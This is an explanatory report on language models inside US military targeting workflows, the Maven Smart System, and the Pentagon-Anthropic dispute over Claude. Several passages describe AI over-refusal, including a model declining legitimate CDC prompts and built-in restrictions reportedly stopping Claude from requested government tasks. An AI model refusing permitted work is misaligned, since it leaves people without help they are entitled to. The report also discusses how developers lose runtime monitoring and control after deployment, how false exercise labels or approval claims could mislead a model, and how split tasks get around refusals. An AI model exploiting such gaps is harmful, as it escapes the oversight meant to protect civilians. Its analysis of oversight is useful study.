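# How a general-purpose AI assistant should behave inside a weapons workflow

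## What a language model does in a targeting system

A general-purpose assistant is a language model sold for many kinds of work, such as drafting, coding and answering questions. Examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Since 2025 at the latest, some of these models have run inside military software, where staff use them in a weapons workflow, the chain of steps from collecting intelligence to striking a target and assessing the result. The company that trains the model (the developer) usually supplies it through a contractor (the integrator), which builds it into its own platform. Much of the work happens on classified networks, where the developer can see little of what users ask or what the model answers.

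It is an open question when a model in a targeting system should decline, mark an answer as doubtful, or stop and pass a decision to a person, and what record it should leave. The answer depends on what the model is doing at each step. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting at the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025).

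### The Maven Smart System

The platform grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the Maven Smart System, the software that users see, from the wider Maven programme, which includes separate work on automatic target recognition. People often call both "Maven". Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, quotes a Marine Corps message that describes the platform as government-owned, contractor-operated commercial software holding the Pentagon's own data and interfaces.

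Maven's basic function is to put many sources of information on one map. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that work now done in one system used to take eight or nine, and people moved detections between them by hand.

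The best-known figure for the labor this saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studies how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through a series of exercises. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This compares an exercise with a war, and it measures efficiency rather than how often either cell chose the right target. Army leaders also described a goal of choosing or dismissing a thousand targets in an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

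Use of Maven has grown quickly from the more than 20,000 users it had in May 2025. The senior Pentagon official James Mazol put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October 2026, Marines at every echelon of the covered commands have been able to get accounts on any network they are allowed to use, and a source told Vincent that this includes the secret and top secret versions. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command uses Maven.

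Many of those users probably never handle a target. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. An assistant on such a platform may therefore get a question about spare parts and a question about a strike within the same minute, with only the text it receives to tell them apart.

### From sensor to strike

US doctrine describes targeting in more detail than Maven's public demonstrations do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with combat assessment. The cycle includes a faster loop for targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls the slower process deliberate targeting and the faster one dynamic targeting. It warns against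 equating them with fixed and mobile targets, because the difference is whether there was time to put the target into a plan.

Either way the work passes through roughly nine steps. Take an invented case, a missile launcher that a drone films beside a warehouse.

1. Collect. Drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and written reports supply the raw material.
2. Detect. An analyst or a piece of software notices an object that might matter. At this point it is only a candidate.
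3. Identify. Sensors and analysts confirm that the object is a launcher and fix its position. If the risk of a mistake is high, or the object may also have a civilian use, the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet it. Their replies exist to make the risk and the uncertainty clear, and do not limit the commander's authority to strike.
4. Nominate. A unit puts the launcher forward, with an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information. A board or similar body validates it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may use force). Hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list.
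5. Match a weapon. Specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would have the desired effect. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, here to the warehouse and anyone inside it.
6. Review legally. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement.
7. Approve. The commander accepts, rejects or changes the proposed list. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
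8. Strike. The order goes to an aircraft, ship or battery. Checks on what the object is continue up to and during the attack.
9. Assess. Analysts estimate the damage, including collateral damage, and may recommend a second strike.

The steps are presented in order partly for convenience. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow steps to run at the same time, and legal considerations apply at validation, in the collateral damage estimate, and again in the fast loop before an engagement. They also stress that no formula makes the decision. A casualty estimate informs the commander's judgement about a strike but cannot replace it.

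Maven puts much of this on one screen. In the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user picks a target that software has detected and compares nearby aircraft or other strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike. A recommendation algorithm can rank the options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result. Probasco describes an earlier version that sent each request up the chain of command for approval and later stored the damage assessments.

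### Computer vision and the language model

That chain uses two kinds of AI, which accounts of "AI targeting" often treat as one. Engineers train or adjust computer-vision models on specialised sets of images to find and label objects, which is mostly the work of detecting and identifying. On a Maven screen, a yellow box marks a possible target in a live drone or satellite feed, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label.

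The language model works with text, including text that other software produces. Palantir connects it to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished Palantir documentation that CSIS reviewed lists three tools. Maven Threads lets a user analyse uploaded documents. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Another feature, which helps decide which intelligence may be shared with allies, includes a policy library that runs on a language model.

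Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can absorb thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop courses of action, or alternative plans for a commander to choose from. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions, received proposed courses of action and then carried parts of the plan forward in the same window. By March 2026 Palantir was describing a more concrete use, in which detections from outside software and drone sensors flowed into Maven and an assistant used them to recommend next steps.

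The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the Pentagon has reportedly used AI to recommend and rank targets in Iran and to evaluate whether striking them would be legal. It does not specify which component did each task, but a language model is the more likely tool for legal evaluation, which involves working with rules and documents.

How much the language model adds is uncertain. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that it multiplies targeting speed by five, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson, puts the gain at five times as many targets a day. Both figures measure speed and appear to come from the same reporting.

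A language model can pass on errors made by a computer vision model. In 2024, according to the Brennan Center, Maven's computer vision algorithms could reportedly identify a tank correctly about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow. These figures are two years old. They also seem to give the share of tanks that the software recognised, whereas someone reading a report needs to know how often an object labelled "tank" really is one. If a language model turns the labels into the sentence "three tanks are parked north of the road", it leaves out both rates, and the sentence reads as equally certain whether the labels were good or poor.

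### The models on classified networks

Claude was for some time the language model in Maven. Customers using commercial versions of Palantir's platform can choose from a catalogue of models, but few were available on classified networks, and Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models there. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. GZERO Media dates Claude's integration into Maven and its use on classified networks to July 2025. That month, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on documents that Biddle's outlet sued to obtain, reports that the prototypes built under those contracts became the basis of AI tools now in use across the classified networks.

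In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract limits on the use of Claude, and the Pentagon began to remove the model. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May, lists eight companies whose technology may run on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the label for networks with secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still settling details and that the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available. Some of the eight, such as Microsoft and Amazon, are included at least partly as infrastructure suppliers.

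In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", that the move was about 90 per cent complete across classified systems, and that the rest was on track to finish by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute, so his comparison is weak evidence of the models' quality, but it does show which models Maven users now work with.

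GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified Pentagon chat portal that more than 1.3 million personnel had used by May 2026. It first offered Gemini, and on 31 August Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the other two models had been added.

### Who can change what

An answer on a Maven screen is the product of several layers, and different people control each of them.

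| Layer | In Maven | What can change there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic at first; later OpenAI and xAI | The model's training, the version on offer, the contract terms the company will accept |
| Integrator | Palantir | The model behind each tool, the data and tools within its reach, the layout of the screen |
| Platform prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's request | The model's role, the format of its answers, the subjects it should avoid |
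| Military user | An analyst, planner or lawyer | The question, the uploaded documents, and whether to check the answer |
| Commander | The officer with authority over the operation | Objectives, priorities, tolerance for risk, and the decision to strike |

The Pentagon is the customer and owner for all of these. It decides which developers may supply models and who gets an account. Maven can restrict data and change its interface according to a user's role or clearance.

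The integrator does more than connect a model to the platform. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows its builders had made with Anthropic's Claude code. One of the two said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir maintains that its platform works with any model. Both can be true, because the platform may connect to any model in a standard way while its prompts are written for one model and get different answers from another. The replacement was in place months later, so the dependence was hard to undo but not permanent.

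Palantir may not write every instruction either. Other people can write them using a tool for building functions without code, and Stanley said at a September conference that operational staff rework the process they receive to improve it. A developer that wants to know how its model will behave in a targeting cell would need to know what officers there have recently typed into the templates.

### Three places to set behaviour

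The developer can set behaviour in training by adjusting the model until it tends to respond in certain ways. The trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is deployed, including on a network the developer cannot access, and works without anyone monitoring the model. This approach is weak because the same habits have to serve every setting. The model has only the text it is given, and a request in an exercise can look exactly like a request in a war. Correcting a bad habit usually means training a new version and getting it onto the network.

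A runtime safeguard is software outside the model that scores or blocks the model's inputs and outputs during use. Engineers can apply it to a single step, for example by blocking any strike order that lacks a recorded approval, and can change it without retraining the model. But someone with access to the network where the model runs has to operate the safeguard, update it and read its alerts. That may be the developer, the integrator or the government.

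A usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit a customer from using the model in certain ways. For instance, Anthropic's earlier terms with the Pentagon restricted using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Such terms bind people but don't change the software, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing a breach.

The contract, the model's training and the platform prompt can set different limits on how the model is used. A contract may permit every lawful use while the model, because of its training, still declines some of them. A contract may also forbid a use that the model will carry out without objection. The platform prompt can change the model's behavior considerably, but only as far as training has taught the model to follow such instructions.

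### Four behaviours, step by step

A model refuses when it declines all or part of a request and says so. Suppose a user asks for a target nomination for a building that the files list as a clinic, and wants the nomination to omit that fact. The model should decline to write the document, but it can still offer an accurate summary of the files. A model over-refuses when it declines a legitimate request that it was there to handle, for example if it won't summarise a report on the launcher because the report mentions missiles.

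An uncertainty flag is a visible statement of how uncertain an output is, and why. At the identification step it might read: "One drone pass in snow supports this identification; a radar image from six hours earlier suggests a fuel truck." The reason matters as much as the doubt because it shows the analyst what to check. A flag is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the model hedges every sentence, its users have nothing to act on.

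In a referral to a human, the model stops and passes a decision to a named person. At the legal review, a planner might ask whether the expected harm to people in the warehouse is proportionate to the military gain. The model can set out the damage estimate, the rules and the gaps in the evidence, but it should refer the judgement to the lawyer on duty, by name, and wait for the reply before continuing. Military doctrine already includes a similar step, in which sensitive targets go up to the Secretary of Defense.

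An audit log is a record of inputs, outputs and approvals that someone can examine later. If the assessment step shows that a supposed launcher was a fuel truck, an investigator needs to see which reports the model drew on, what it wrote, which version was running and who approved the strike. The target folders described in the 2018 doctrine hold the intelligence and legal information, but the description doesn't include prompts. Software around the model has to keep most of this record, though the model can help by naming its sources in each answer.

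### Advising, acting under approval, acting alone

How much these behaviours matter depends on what happens after the model produces its output. When the model advises, it writes something and a person does whatever comes next. When it acts under approval, it prepares a step, such as filing a nomination or redirecting a drone's camera, and the step goes ahead only after a person confirms it. When it acts alone, it takes the step without confirmation.

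Public accounts of Maven mostly show a language model giving advice. There are some signs that it also acts with approval, as in the 2023 demonstration where the analyst moved parts of a plan forward from the chat window. The language model does not order a strike in any of the demonstrations described above, but Pentagon policy would not rule out a weapon that did. The Brennan Center explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that identify and fire on targets without human involvement, provided that senior officials have reviewed whether they leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

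The three labels fit single actions better than whole systems. One assistant might search a database alone, ask before it moves a camera, and only advise on the strike. The labels can also mislead. A person who has 72 seconds to confirm a step and is prone to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking) may approve everything. The model is then acting alone in practice. An uncertainty flag does little in that situation because nobody has time to read it. If the doubt is serious, the model has to stop and refer the decision, and the platform has to hold the step until someone answers.

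## Claude Gov on classified networks: what the developer cannot see

Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a military network, it cannot read what users type, change the model or switch it off. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made these findings in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), in a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. They concern Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for US national security users. The Pentagon has now moved nearly all its classified work to other companies' models, but the findings still matter because any developer that delivers a model on the same terms will be equally unable to see how it is used.

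US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly that June. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected agencies to use the models for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning, and that only people working in classified environments had access. Classified use therefore began at least a month before July 2025, the date GZERO Media gives.

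### After delivery

Judge Lin took most of the technical facts from sworn declarations by the chief science officer and the head of public sector at Anthropic, a party to the case. The government had strong reason to contest these declarations but offered no evidence against them, and the judge treated its silence as a concession that Anthropic could not interfere with a model during an operation. This makes the account more reliable than a company's usual description of its own product, although the government's choice not to dispute it does not prove it true.

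Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. From then on the model is static, because training sets the numbers that determine its answers (its weights) and using the model does not change them. It therefore cannot get worse as Anthropic introduces new data, which is the "drift" that Emil Michael, whose memo justified the supply chain label, had warned about. Anthropic also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To change how it behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it and the Pentagon approves it.

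A static model can still give different answers from month to month because its inputs change. Palantir may rewrite a prompt, an officer may edit a template, or a new data source may supply worse labels. An analyst who notices the difference may not be able to tell whether the model or something around it has changed. The model's information also goes out of date. If Anthropic trained the model before a war began, the model has no information about which bridge has fallen or which school has become a barracks unless someone supplies it.

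Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, responded to the accusation of possible sabotage in a sworn statement in March 2026. "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" he wrote, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (AI News, 2026), which carries WIRED's reporting. He added that Anthropic staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model during an operation. Any update would need approval from both the government and its cloud provider.

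In April the company's lawyers repeated the argument to a federal appeals court in Washington. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems" once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform. Classifiers are small models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless, and probes look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. Axios, in *Anthropic*, summarized the filing as denying that the company had any visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" after deployment.

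The lawyers limited their claim to "existing arrangements", which matters because Anthropic's lack of access comes from how the parties set up this deployment, not from anything inherent in language models. A different contract could let a developer run its own safeguards on the network.

The claim also covers only the model already in place. In September, the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon under a different law from the one before Judge Lin. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court answered the kill-switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The two courts' findings on this point are consistent, because Anthropic can have a great deal of influence over the next model without any control over the one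 in use. It therefore has to use training to instil whatever behaviour it wants from the model in a targeting cell, probably without knowing what that cell will ask.

### What remains of the commercial protections

The Claude that businesses and the public use has three layers of protection, which Judge Lin describes as training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps a version of each, but two are much weaker.

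| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Also present, with adjustments for national security work; fixed at delivery |
| Runtime safeguard | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful in real time, and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts; Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene |
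| Usage policy | Users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes | Fewer restrictions; a contract term that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |

Anthropic adjusted Claude Gov's training partly to remove refusals. The commercial model may decline to work with classified material, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it better. Intelligence analysts work with classified documents all day, and a model that refused them because of their markings would be useless. But Anthropic had to decide in advance which of the commercial model's cautious behaviors made sense on a classified network.

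The risk-score monitor is a weak runtime safeguard because it keeps a record but has no effect on what the model does. If anyone reads the scores, it must be someone in government or at a contractor, and they may find the scores hard to interpret. Most prompts in a targeting cell concern weapons or people whom someone may want to kill, so a monitor tuned for the public would probably rate nearly all of them as dangerous, and the reader would learn little from a high score. The monitor also scores prompts, and the problem is often not in the prompt. If an analyst asks for a routine translation and the model mistranslates "bus" as "truck", the prompt looks harmless, but the mistake may matter a great deal.

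By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the commercial product, real-time safeguards can help enforce a usage policy by catching breaches as they happen. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic can rely only on a promise to follow the policy and has no direct way to find out whether users keep it.

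The developer can ask how customers use its model, but asking can make them distrust it. In early 2026 an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael's memo nevertheless cited the question as a reason for distrust. A developer that cannot see logs has few other ways to find out, and after this episode other companies may hesitate to ask.

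### How mistakes reach the developer

The developer's lack of access hides ordinary failures as well as misuse. A developer can fix a failure when it hears about it, as Anthropic did in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts, presumably questions about dangerous diseases that the agency has to ask and most people do not. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

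This was over-refusal, and the model could hardly have avoided it alone, because an epidemiologist and a poisoner can type the same question about a pathogen. People at Anthropic solved the problem by going outside the conversation to find out who the customer was and what it needed.

The same repair would take longer on a classified network. An analyst would have to notice the bad answer and think it worth reporting. Because the prompt might be secret, the report would have to go to someone with a clearance. Anthropic held Top Secret clearances, after 18 months of vetting, so at least some of its staff could have received the report. The company would then have to train a new model and wait for others to test and install it. Meanwhile, users would probably find a wording that avoided the refusal, and the developer would never learn of it.

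Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over contract terms, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. The model may have performed well, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence of that, because the developer hears only what customers choose to pass on and analysts cannot report mistakes they don't notice.

The Pentagon's knowledge of the model is also limited. It can collect every prompt and answer, but it cannot easily tell why the model gave a particular answer or how it will respond to something new. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic knows how it trained the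 model but has never seen it at work in a targeting cell.

### The model sees only a fragment

The model has less information than either of them. It receives some standing instructions, a request and perhaps a few documents or search results. It cannot see the room, the screen next to it or the order that started the work. It sees even less on a platform such as Maven, where staff can build functions that send a language model one small piece of a larger task. One function may send it a paragraph to translate, another may send a list of coordinates to tidy, and a third may ask for a five-line summary of 30 reports. Unless the platform stores the earlier exchanges and supplies them again, each call is a new conversation for the model.

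The model therefore cannot reliably tell an exercise from a strike. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists both "modeling and simulation" and "operational planning" among the military uses of Claude, so the same model may well have been used for both. Clues such as an invented country or a future date may reveal an exercise. But people who design exercises try to make them realistic, and may well use real maps, units and message formats. Forces often label exercise messages, which helps when the label reaches the model. But someone may cut the label off when pasting a paragraph, or add it to a real request because it makes the model more cooperative.

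Claims of authority raise the same difficulty. A user may type that a military lawyer has approved a list. The claim may be true, false, or true only of yesterday's list. If the model has access to the approval system, it can look for a record. Otherwise it has only the user's statement, and a dishonest user would type the same words as a sincere one.

Dividing the work also weakens refusal. In the earlier example, the model could decline because a user openly asked for a target nomination that hid a clinic. But suppose one function translates the reports, another extracts the coordinates, and a third drafts a paragraph from a form with no field for civilian use. The model could do each task properly, and no single request would contain anything to refuse, yet the finished nomination would omit the clinic even if nobody had planned to hide it.

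### One list in three settings

Suppose a function sends the model a list of 40 sites, each with a grid reference and a short description, and the instruction "Merge the duplicates and return the rest in order of priority." Entry 14 is "school, closed" and entry 31 is "two-storey building, vehicles at night". The grid references have six figures, so each identifies only a 100-metre square, and the squares for these two entries touch. The entries may describe one building or two, and the text includes no explanation of what the list is for.

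When a headquarters is running an exercise against an invented enemy, the model should do the work and note that entries 14 and 31 may be the same building. If it guesses wrong, the staff lose some time and perhaps learn something in the review afterwards. Refusing would be overcautious, and the staff would learn to keep lists of sites away from the assistant.

On a no-strike list, the dangerous mistake is to merge entries for two different buildings, because a protected building then drops off the list. If the model is unsure whether two entries describe the same building, it should keep both and note the doubt. An analyst can remove the redundant entry later if they turn out to be the same. The order of entries hardly matters, since everything on the list is off limits.

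When the model is preparing a target list for tonight, either merging two entries or keeping them apart can do harm. If it merges entries for two different buildings, the vehicles seen at one become evidence against the other. If it keeps apart two entries for the same building, entry 31 goes forward without a warning that it may be a school. The model should leave both entries out of the ranking, explain why, and ask the officer who validates targets whether they describe the same building. The list should not move on until that officer answers. The model should also ask for the commander's priorities, because "priority" on a target list depends on the commander's guidance, which the model should not invent.

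The request might also say, "Legal has cleared all 40 sites." This changes little in the exercise. With the target list, the model still can't tell from that sentence whether the lawyer knew that entry 31 might be the school. The model should report the sentence as the user's statement and note that it has no approval record. It should not put "legally approved" at the top of the list, because the next reader would take that for a finding.

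Keeping both entries and stating the doubt works as a default in all three settings. It adds only one line in the exercise, is correct on the no-strike list, and at least preserves the warning on the target list. Stopping the whole job does not work as a default, because a model that halted at every possible duplicate would ruin the exercise and slow down a great deal of harmless office work, and people would soon stop using it. The model needs to know the setting before it can tell when to stop. It can ask what the list is for in a chat window, but there may be nobody to reply in an automated function.

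The model has little context, and the customer knows the setting while the developer does not. These are good reasons for the model not to judge whether an operation is lawful or wise. A refusal based on a guess about the wider operation will often be wrong, as some of the refusals at the CDC were. But the model should still report what the text contains. Entry 14 includes the word "school", and the model can repeat it without knowing anything about the operation. The analyst who receives the list may also be working from a fragment, and the officer who approves the strike may see only what survives the merging.

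### What falls to training, the prompt and the customer

Training has to teach the model habits that are right in any setting. When it summarises or merges items, it should keep each warning attached to the item it concerns. It should present claims as claims and state any assumptions it makes. The model also has to learn how far to trust a description of its own situation. One workable test is to ask what would happen if the description were false. If a user labels a real list as an exercise and asks the model to find duplicates, the false label does little damage, because the model would have helped anyway and would still have flagged the school. But the model should not rely on the label as a reason to leave the school unflagged.

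The integrator can easily supply much of the missing context. Palantir, or whoever builds the function, knows whether it feeds a no-strike list or a target list. The platform prompt can state this, along with whether the work is live, which step comes next and whether a person reads the output before that step. It should also name the officer or desk that takes referrals, so that the model can refer decisions to them. For claims of approval, access to the approval records is better than any wording in the prompt, because the model can then check the entry for the list and date in question. The integrator also decides how the platform divides the work, and if a function strips the descriptions from the coordinates before the model sees them, the model cannot mention the school, however well it was trained.

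A prompt template labelled "exercise" may stay in use after the exercise ends, and neither the model nor its developer will detect the error. The customer is responsible for keeping such labels accurate and for judging priority and lawfulness. The Pentagon also controls the prompts and answers that a developer would need to learn from mistakes. Unless Pentagon staff read the risk scores and send back examples of bad answers in a form the developer is allowed to see, the developer will train the next version without knowing how the last one behaved.

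## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who may limit what the model does

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer over contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing on a classified network. In early 2026 the company refused to let the department use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the department designated it a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the designation was legal. The dispute is directly relevant to how a model should behave in a targeting system because the Pentagon eventually based its case on the fear that a model would refuse a task during an operation.

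### From a contract clause to two lawsuits

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat portal. According to the undisputed facts in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such an any-lawful-use clause, the law is the only limit on use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

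On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every department contract for AI services, telling officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to include "any lawful use" language. Amodei and Michael were already exchanging emails and draft terms, and Judge Lin later described these private negotiations as consistently respectful.

The Pentagon and Anthropic still disagree about what an Anthropic executive meant by asking about Claude's use in an operation abroad. *Bot Mutiny* cites press reports that the question went to Palantir. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer said that the executive had questioned whether the use was right, and that the exact words were unsuitable for the public record, according to Parloff's live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The documents before Judge Lin did not show whether the executive was worried about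 morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the work. A buyer should welcome a supplier's question about ability, but might reasonably resent one about the ethics of a mission already under way.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

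Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

The only written analysis the government could show Judge Lin came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, and rose further when it claimed a role in approving operations, argued its case in the press and questioned how the military was using its technology. The claim about approving operations referred to an offer to consider exceptions by telephone. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close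 here."

The Pentagon and Anthropic did not reach a deal. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two statutes and challenges under one of them can be filed only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The Pentagon's case

An army can take a rifle apart to check that it meets its specification. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, told Judge Lin that nobody can do this with a frontier AI model, which is enormous and opaque. The weights contain no readable list of the requests the model will decline, so a buyer has to try requests and see how the model responds.

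The buyer also can't do this just once, because a military wants the newest models and the developer trains each one before delivery. Parloff reports the argument that every update gives the developer another chance to quietly add a guardrail, a built-in restriction on what the model will do. A contract gives limited protection, because a company could sign an any-lawful-use clause and still deliver a model that declines some lawful tasks. The government made this point in a court filing, writing that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

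The harm from a refusal depends on when the model refuses. An analyst preparing a routine report may lose only a few minutes, but if the model stops while a headquarters is matching weapons to a missile launcher that is about to fire, people may die because the staff had come to rely on it. The appeals court's majority gave this danger considerable weight. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making important operations fail.

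Officials also objected to the source of the restrictions. Harlow warned that a "corporate moral judgment" might enter a future version of Claude. Anthropic openly trains values into its models and describes them in a published document called Claude's constitution. For the Pentagon, this means that a private company's ethics could affect a military decision, even though nobody elected the company and no officer can overrule it in the moment.

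That objection is reasonable, but it would apply to any developer. A model that complies with every lawful request has also learned a value, deference to the customer, that someone at the company chose. A published document at least lets a buyer read what the developer was aiming for, which the buyer couldn't learn from the model's weights.

The government's preferred example of an unwanted refusal was the CDC's trouble with Claude in 2025. Harlow argued that a guardrail had blocked the agency from using the model in a way it was entitled to, and that the Pentagon feared the same thing where the lives of soldiers and civilians were at stake. Judge Lin pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions that the government version did not.

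The CDC case supports the Pentagon on an important point, because it shows that a model can refuse legitimate work even when its developer wants it to help. The Pentagon therefore has reason for concern even without showing bad faith. The case is weaker evidence about Claude Gov. It also gives little reason to single out Anthropic, since any company that trains a model for the public and sells it to a specialist agency could have the same problem.

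The appeals court relied on more than one incident. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted in its opinion that built-in restrictions had repeatedly stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. How much this should count against the model depends on the tasks. Refusing to summarise a report because it is marked secret is a defect, but the model should refuse to leave a clinic out of a target folder.

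Testing is the obvious way to catch a hidden bias. Before approving each new Claude model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained anywhere in its record why such tests would miss a hidden bias.

Tests could miss a rare refusal. Suppose a model wrongly declines one legitimate request in 2,000, at random. A test of 500 prompts would have about a 78 per cent chance of finding no refusals, while a platform that sent the model 100,000 requests a day would get about 50 a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that passes a test may still wrongly refuse requests in use. The calculation would be the same for any other company's model. Rare refusals are therefore a good reason to run larger tests and have a way to continue the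 work when the model refuses, but they don't make a strong case for excluding a single supplier.

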